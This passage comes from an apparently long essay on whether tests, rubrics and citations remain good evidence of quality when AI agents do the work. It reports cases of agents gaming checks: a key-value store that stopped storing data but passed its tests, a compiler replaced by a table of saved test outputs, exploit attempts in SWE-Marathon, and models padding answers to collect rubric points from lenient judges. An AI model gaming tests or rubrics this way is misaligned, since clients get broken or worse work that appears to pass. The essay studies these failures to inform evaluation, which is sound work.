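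In one assignment, the program had to return the median of three numbers. A student's version failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six tests GenProg worked with, because only one of them (2, 0, 1) had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's original correctly returned 6.

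The students' final programs also passed the instructor's tests more reliably than they passed the other suite, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between students and tools. Inexperience may be part of the reason. But the course also tied each student's grade to the number of tests passed, and students could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. So people's trust in small test suites probably rests on experience with competent developers who have reasons to care about more than the tests, and doesn't extend to everyone who writes code.

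### What maintainers accept

Agents built on language models program far better than GenProg, and most of their patches do more than delete code. The people best placed to judge these patches are maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, or "merges", into its code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38% of tasks, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff reviewed some of the patches by hand, and none was ready to merge. The core solution often worked, but the patches had too few tests of their own, broke formatting rules or were poorly written.

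METR (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects, in which an automated grader runs tests on each patch. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches were human and which were by models.

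The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from reviewers this strict and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated score (standard error 2.7).

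For someone deciding what to do with a patch that has passed, the more useful number is the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge. METR puts it at roughly half after the adjustment. Its published averages imply about 40% before the adjustment, compared with 68% for the human patches. (The unadjusted gap is 34.9 points. Together with the adjusted one, that puts the average automated score near 58% and average acceptance near 23%.)

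Maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, others because they broke other code, and others because they did not solve the issue. They accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

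A rejection for style is a different kind of failure from GenProg's deletions, because the tests never measured whether code was readable. Human contributors who know a project well enough to fix a bug in it have usually also learned its conventions, so their working patches tend to have tolerable style. An agent can get the behaviour right without learning those conventions.

METR's result doesn't establish that tests are worse evidence about agents than about people. The human patches had been through review and revision before the projects merged them, whereas the agents submitted one attempt and got no feedback. The study didn't include human first drafts that passed the same tests, and those might have done badly too. METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which would have helped the humans.

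METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The study covers only a fifth of one benchmark, and most of the changes were small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 tasks.

Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The agents' automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error is 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

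The newest model in that study dates from September 2025. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post that reanalysed METR's trend, pointed out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. The closest measurement since then is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, each with a list of conditions for merging. A patch scores zero if it misses any condition the maintainer considers essential. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

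These figures can't be compared with METR's because Cognition selected the tasks for difficulty, used automated tests and judge models to apply the maintainers' conditions, and had no human baseline. But one task illustrates what ordinary tests miss. The model had to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in the program. For messages several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each long message will go to the new destination. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge.

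### Agents that can see the tests

On SWE-bench, agents don't see the tests used to grade them. In everyday use, an agent can often run the tests as many times as it likes and use them to find a shortcut.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports an example that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at the AI Conference. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern generated from a single starting number, so the new version kept that number and recalculated each value when a test requested it.

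*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to two omissions. The written requirements did not say that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied, which Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to write down. The tests also used predictable values, although real users' data is not predictable. Adding the missing requirement would not have changed the test result, but unpredictable test values would have exposed this particular trick.

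They argue that a human expert would probably have rejected such a version however fast it was, because every database developer knows what a database is for. This is plausible, though they did not test it on developers. The case fits the worst situation in the theory of correlated proxies. Almost all key-value stores that people have written for use keep their data, so the past correlation between speed and usefulness is no safeguard against a fast one that doesn't. But a single anecdote can't show how common these shortcuts are.

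*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) systematically compared how agents' code performed on visible and held-out tests in 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an entire operating system. The agents got a written specification and a visible test suite they could run repeatedly. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests checked combinations of the same features, all of which the specification required. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. Each task came with a reference program that passed both suites, so a perfect score was possible.

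Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely, with weaker models doing worst. The visible tests had therefore stopped distinguishing good programs from bad ones, even though the differences were large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its search. Stronger models dropped less, but they all still scored lower on the held-out tests.

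Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The line Zhao and colleagues fitted to the worst tenth of cases rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so gaps still varied widely among programs of similar size.

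Three of the generated programs show how differently a high visible score can arise.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |

In the first case, the agent wrote a 7,900-line compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that recognised each test program and printed the saved output. The search procedure kept the version with the highest visible score, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the table. Selecting on test results lowers quality when, as here, poor work scores higher than good work.

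Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and the database is more typical. Each of its features worked in isolation, but the code for grouping rows didn't account for columns from a joined table. The agent could pass the tests without making the features work together.

More searching did not reliably help, because later steps often added fixes for single features. Adding tests of feature combinations to the visible suite had mixed results. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, probably because the agent could do the work and only lacked a reason to. But the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed.

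Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but their design can't show that reward hacking causes it. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an honest programmer could also do well on the first suite and badly on the second. This study, too, lacks a human baseline. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't alone evidence of reward hacking. It instead uses a judge model to classify solutions as cheating or not, based on the code and both sets of tests. After training in a separate environment where cheating was rewarded, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

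The program is broken whether the agent cheated or merely fell short, so that distinction matters less to a client than how much of the work the visible tests leave unchecked. Hidden functional failures seem to be less common in small fixes to existing software. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. When an agent writes a whole system, there are many more places where the parts can fail to fit together, but usually not many more tests.

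Well-guarded tests can hold up even when agents look for ways around them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents software tasks that run for many hours. On 15 of the 20 tasks it audited, at least one run attempted an exploit, and some attempts took more than 30 steps. None earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (units of text) as honest work on the same task. If the checks had let the exploits through, cheating would have taken far fewer tokens than doing the job, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires.

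### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject good code. When a developer fixes a bug, the tests that accompany the fix often check details of that solution, such as the name of a new function or the exact wording of an error message. This does no harm as long as the tests are run only on the developer's own patch, but another patch that solves the same problem will fail if it gives the function a different name.

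OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. Based on these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro to other developers.

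Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description, which caused many working solutions to fail. Others had descriptions that left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behaviour. Others, as with GenProg, had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The two reviews differed most over this last group, which made up 9.4% of all tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent-assisted one.

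OpenAI attributes these faults to how the tasks were created. The descriptions, code and tests came out of often long conversations between contributors and maintainers, who could ask each other what was meant. An agent that is given only the description and judged only by the tests works without the conversations that settled the ambiguities.

How often good code fails depends on the benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that SWE-bench Verified's grader had rejected. They found that a valid patch had failed on only one issue. People had already screened that benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes. METR's check was small, and the patches were not chosen at random. OpenAI's separate audit of the same benchmark also found fundamental design problems.

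Overly strict tests make both passes and failures less informative. In the invented example of the filter reports, a passing report by an established human author had a 93% chance of being good. If needless demands halve the number of good reports that pass, that chance falls to 87%, and the foundation rejects more than half of the good work. An agent that can see the test results can easily rename functions and copy error messages until the tests pass, which raises its score without improving the code.

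The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. These passes all count as successes, but some may be incomplete fixes that thin tests let through, and others may come from models that guessed an unstated detail or had seen the original solution during training.

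## Does covering every required item still show that an answer is good?

Medical advice and consulting reports can't be tested by running them, as code can, so people who have to grade them consistently often write a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. A judge decides which criteria the work meets, and the score is the share of the available points that the work earns. The judge is often a language model, called a judge model, that receives the work and the rubric and outputs yes or no for each criterion.

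Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula, in which faults to avoid have negative weights:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose the foundation wrote this rubric for its filter report.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reaches the conclusion that the best trials support | 5 |
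| Gives the cost per household | 3 |
| Describes the limits of the studies | 2 |
| Compares three types of filter | 2 |
| Misquotes a study | −3 |

A report that reaches the right conclusion and misquotes nothing, but leaves out the other required items, scores (5 + 3) / 15, or 53%. A report that reaches the wrong conclusion but meets every other requirement scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 67%.

A person would rarely write the second report, because someone who can compare three filters and explain the weaknesses of the trials has normally read the trials closely enough to get the conclusion right. Coverage, the share of required items that a piece of work contains, is therefore decent evidence that a human author understood the task. It is better evidence if the author, like a student in an exam, hasn't seen the list and had to work out which items mattered.

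Clients usually put their requirements in the brief, so an agent sees them. Mahmoud and colleagues' data show how much this can help. A small model with no extra training earned 25% of the available points on medical questions, and 75% with the rubric in its instructions, though it knew no more medicine than before. About half the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that state a specific fact, for instance that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A model can copy such a fact into its answer.

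### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI then trained the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score well without seeing the rubrics. In separate runs, they trained it on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, awarded the points in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others.

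Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers as a check on these judges. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the majority of this reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

The study's main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise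 under the weak judge in medicine.

The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's total credit was false. It can also rise because the model is running out of real improvements. By the panel's scoring, coverage in the weak-judge medical run rose from 25% to about 38% and then fell to 36%, still well above where it began. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model's score similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.32.

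The weak judge's score kept rising to the end, so a developer watching it would not have known when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model improves. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

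Before training, the two judges seemed similar. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had labeled pass or fail, the weak judge scored 76 on a 100-point accuracy measure and the strong judge scored 80, about the same as the panel models. Yet the weak judge later gave roughly seven times as many false credits as the strong judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 false credits by cause, and three causes were about equally common. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, if a filter report must give both the size and the length of a trial, such a judge accepts the size alone, even though its instructions require every part. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state but a reader could infer from it. In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a passage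 about water quality where the criterion asked for the rate of illness. The strong judge made these mistakes less often, but in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether judges look for the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that a particular criterion asked for and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced the share of answers given credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

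Fan and Yoon call these awards vacuous credit. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but it still gets the credit.

The two studies used different rubrics, which may partly explain how a judge that agrees with a strong panel on 83% of criteria could be so insensitive to content. But specific advice and the generic remarks around it also tend to occur together in ordinary answers, so a judge that responds to the remarks will usually be right. Such a judge would still credit the remarks after the advice was deleted, or if a model learned to produce only the remarks.

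In Fan and Yoon's training runs, the training judge's scores rose while a stronger panel's scores fell. To address this, they have the judge rate whether the answer satisfies each criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three ratings counts. The full method, which also revises the criteria and their weights during training, beat ordinary rubric training by 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with known answers. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores on two other tests by 1.2 and 2.6 points, so these checks probably explain only part of the gain. Each result comes from a single training run.

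### A careful judge can prefer the worse answer

A strong judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

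| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, because the optimised model ended up below its starting point. That result depends, though, on how the judges rated answers without a rubric. They were instructed to mark down padding and digressions, and to base the correctness rating on the number of false claims. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters against 2,086), so they could contain more errors without being less accurate sentence by sentence. That seems to be roughly what happened. Among answers to the same question, those that covered more of the rubric contained more false claims, which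 is still worse for a patient, although the share of claims that were false barely changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Experts find it much easier to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. After training, the model's score on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while its score on the criteria for errors and unwanted content slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

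The strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even the science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the judges had no rubric.

### Easy points that make up for the decisive one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced it to how the points are added up. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was the score on a set of consensus criteria, also written by physicians but not used in training. These criteria test whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from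 54.1 to 26.0. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting that care.

A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a feverish baby needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while a reminder to give fluids takes almost none. If both are worth the same, training does not favour the decision, and a model that gets it wrong can make up the points with reminders. The foundation's rubric has this weakness even though it gives the conclusion the largest weight, because cost and study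 limits together are worth as much.

To check this before any training, the study edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The two right-hand columns show a proposed repair.

| Edit | Criteria scored one by one | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a required item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
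| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the ordinary reward, an answer that loses its key recommendation but gains one name scores about six points higher. Correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for earned even more, at 22.7 points. The reward therefore favoured adding almost anything relevant, including real substance, over getting the decision right.

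The repair puts related criteria into groups and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, the expected gain from meeting one of them is

(group's weight / total weight) × probability that the answer meets all the others in the group.

Meeting one easy criterion adds little to the score if the answer is unlikely to meet the rest of its group. Suppose a group has four criteria and an answer has an independent, even chance of meeting each of the first three. Meeting the fourth then adds an eighth of the group's weight on average. If the answer already meets the first three, meeting the fourth adds the full weight.

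For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the study sorted 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the tests to expect and clear communication. A language model then rewrote each group as a short description and added a condition that makes an answer fail that group. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

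The next table compares this repair with other changes to the reward. The figures are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria scored one by one and added | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
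| Same, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

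Length alone doesn't explain the collapse. Cutting the answers by 42% recovered only about one point, and the model trained on rewritten groups did much better with longer answers. Length may still have contributed, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3 at its strongest setting, but the model learned little and coverage reached only 28.4.

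Requiring every criterion in a group does not seem essential either. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well (36.3), and so did asking the judge for one overall score. All these versions stop rewarding each criterion separately. None of them comes close to the untrained model on appropriateness, perhaps because points still add up across groups and because deleting the key recommendation still lowers the score so little.

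Using rubrics only to select training answers did no such harm. The study also trained a model to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score. That model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and matched the rewritten groups on coverage. This fits the limit on how far best-of-n selection can spread a bad kind of answer, though part of the benefit may come from whichever model wrote the answers. The imitating model also lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

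### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this, because grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which missing criteria alone can't explain. The evidence that summing the criteria is at fault is also of a stronger kind, since it comes from changing the reward and training again, while Mahmoud and colleagues only observed which criteria improved alongside longer answers and more errors.

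But the study's own results suggest that missing criteria matter too. Adding a single criterion, which required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping. Rewritten groups recovered 10.8 points, and the two changes together recovered 17.1, so they seem to fix partly separate problems. However, the added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, so it may have taught the model to pass that test in particular. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did nothing, but this is only weak evidence against Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because changing the weights can't penalise a fault that no criterion describes.

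A client should respond differently to each explanation. If the problem is adding up the points, the foundation should reject any report with the wrong conclusion, however many other points it earns. If criteria are missing, it should add some about errors and padding. Given these results, it should do both and expect part of the problem to remain.

### Where training on coverage helped

The collapse was largest in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored answers in all four fields on the same general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. Two judge models also compared answers from the trained and untrained models without using a rubric.

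| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The percentages leave out ties and cases where a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. Results improved in writing, and in dialogue both judges chose the trained model more often despite its lower appropriateness. In science the judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers, which were more complete but more repetitive. The extra material apparently justified the added length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts but not in GPT-5.6-luna's. A reader who wants a thorough survey of a scientific question might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a worried parent deciding whether to call an ambulance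 would have little use for thoroughness.

The science rubrics required things like a derivation, which a model can't provide just by naming a topic. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. This may explain why the harm was smaller in science than in medicine, but the science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. The study does not firmly explain the improvement in writing.

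All of these experiments used small models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the answers ran to a few pages at most. The models did not search, run code or revise files as agents do. Other models judged the quality of the answers, and the size of the effect depends on which judge was used. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall in appropriateness was 8 points, not 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the 28-point figure, agrees with physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but it is noticeably worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The studies show that coverage became worse evidence of quality after models were trained on it, but they included no answers by people, so we can't tell how the result compares with human work.

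### Consulting reports and freelance jobs

Benchmarks of longer deliverables come closer to what clients buy, and some use expert graders. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 consulting tasks to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They checked each of the 210 reports against about 15 yes-or-no criteria written for its task. Former consultants also scored each report from 0 to 3 on data, reasoning, relevance, execution and format. A report counted as acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks and its expert scores averaged at least 2.5 with no zeros. For each agent, between 13% and 16% of reports were acceptable.

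Across all the reports, the share of checks passed correlated at 0.80 with the average expert score, so the checks distinguished good reports from bad ones quite well. But of the 59 reports that passed at least 80% of the checks, only 29 were acceptable. This is close to METR's finding that maintainers would merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Thirteen of the other 30 reports had no expert score below 2 and just fell short of the required average.

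In one task, an agent had to compare a call centre with its competitors. The brief required a table with five rows, two sections with word limits and exact wording for the final recommendation. The centre's average call took 6.8 minutes, and the headline figure for the best competitors was 5.5, but a footnote in the supplied files corrected that figure to 6.2. A report could therefore contain every required part, including the right recommendation, and still put the gap at 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6.

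The experts' scores for data and for format had the weakest correlation of any pair (0.45), so a complete, well-organised report could still contain wrong figures. But the study is limited evidence about coverage. Many of its checks test whether an answer is right, not just whether an item is present, so a coverage check alone would probably do worse. One expert graded each report and another reviewed the grading, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would agree if they graded independently. The count of 59 comes from an appendix that also gives acceptance rates that conflict with the main results.

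*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 322 simple, well-defined jobs selected from those that clients had paid for on the marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job and graded the agents' work. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion, so optional extras could not make up for a missed essential. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% of the jobs at the first attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 completed about 20% each. Full coverage was still hard for these models, which are now well over a year old, and failure to achieve it was informative about the quality of their work.

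*UpBench* can't show whether the completed jobs were good. The freelancers had to write criteria that anyone could verify within a minute or two, and their instructions gave "Analysis is thorough and insightful" as an example of a bad criterion. Graders were told to check compliance and ignore other aspects of quality. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the criteria is not the same as acceptance by a client, who also cares about taste, polish and communication. Their rules are sensible if the aim is consistent grading, but they also push criteria towards things whose presence is easy to see.

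The same tendency shows up in *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents on realistic office work. A language model drafted its rubrics before any agent had done the tasks. Of the 2,308 criteria, 34% concern completeness, 11% concern whether things function correctly, and 6% concern factual correctness and faithfulness to sources. These percentages count criteria without weighting them, so they aren't directly comparable with the 90.2% in the medical rubrics.

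Testing whether coverage is worse evidence of quality for agents than for people requires work by both, graded on the same rubric. *FinProBench* (2026) is designed for this comparison in finance. Its quality control includes checking that each task's rubric separates an expert's deliverable from degraded or model-written versions. Rubrics chosen that way could favour people, so the benchmark's main comparison uses a more general rubric that isn't based on the assumption that the expert wins.

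Some rubrics are much more complete than the medical ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had experts review papers that agents wrote on open scientific problems. Its rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses the experts named, and the automated grading agreed with the experts on about 80% of the weaknesses covered. The criticisms the rubrics missed were mostly matters of judgement, such as a complaint that a paper told no story, and were concentrated in the papers that experts criticised most. The rubrics address the faults that agents' papers have now, but training agents to score well on them could produce faults that reviewers haven't seen yet.

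## Do citations still show that a report is well founded?

A reader can count a report's sources without knowing anything about water filters. The foundation asks for 20 because it assumes that an author who cites many sources has read widely and that the sources support the report's claims. Researchers have tested both assumptions on human authors, mostly in journal articles.

### What references show about human authors

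Decent evidence supports the first assumption. *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2023) reviewed studies from more than ten fields and found that articles with longer reference lists tend to be cited more often. *Citations increase with manuscript length, author number, and references cited* (Fox, Paine and Sauterey, 2016) examined 26,088 articles from 32 ecology journals. After accounting for length and number of authors, it found that an article with 10% more references than the median (59 instead of 54) received 3.3% more citations on average. The relationship was positive in every journal.

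How often a paper is cited is only a rough measure of its quality, and Kousha and Thelwall note that no study has proved that longer reference lists cause more citations. Fox and colleagues think that papers with more data and ideas need more references and also give later authors more to cite. But a long list might also make a paper easier to find in databases, or prompt the people it cites to cite it in return. Some researchers have advised authors to cite more so that they will be cited more. In *Which factors help authors produce the highest impact research?*, Didegah and Thelwall doubt that padding a paper with irrelevant references would work, since the correlation between references and citations presumably reflects the underlying research.

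The second assumption is weaker. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked the sources that medical authors had cited. Of about 32,000 cited claims and references, 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. The first such study, from 1985, found a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose sources never mentioned the condition. A smaller error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The foundation's fact-checking script would miss this error because the number 42 appears in the source.

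An earlier review by the same two researchers, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. The newer review's figure is lower because it adjusts for authors often citing a source more than once. The older studies give 17.0% when recalculated that way, and the error rate has been flat since the 1980s. Results vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new one could find anything from 5% to 46%.

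They also found that the number of references was unrelated to the error rate in 14 studies and related to it in only two. So a long list from a human author is some evidence of how widely the author read, but very little evidence that the claims match the sources. Readers have mostly trusted that they match, and in medicine about five in six did. At that rate, a human report with 20 citations would have three or four wrong, one or two of them seriously. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that reference numbers may be only "the trappings of credibility".

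### Four things to check

A client can count a report's citations, confirm that the sources exist, check that they are on topic, or compare them with the claims they are cited for. Only the last check directly tests whether the report is well founded. The other three provide some evidence of this when a person wrote the report, because people usually draw both their citations and their claims from the sources they read.

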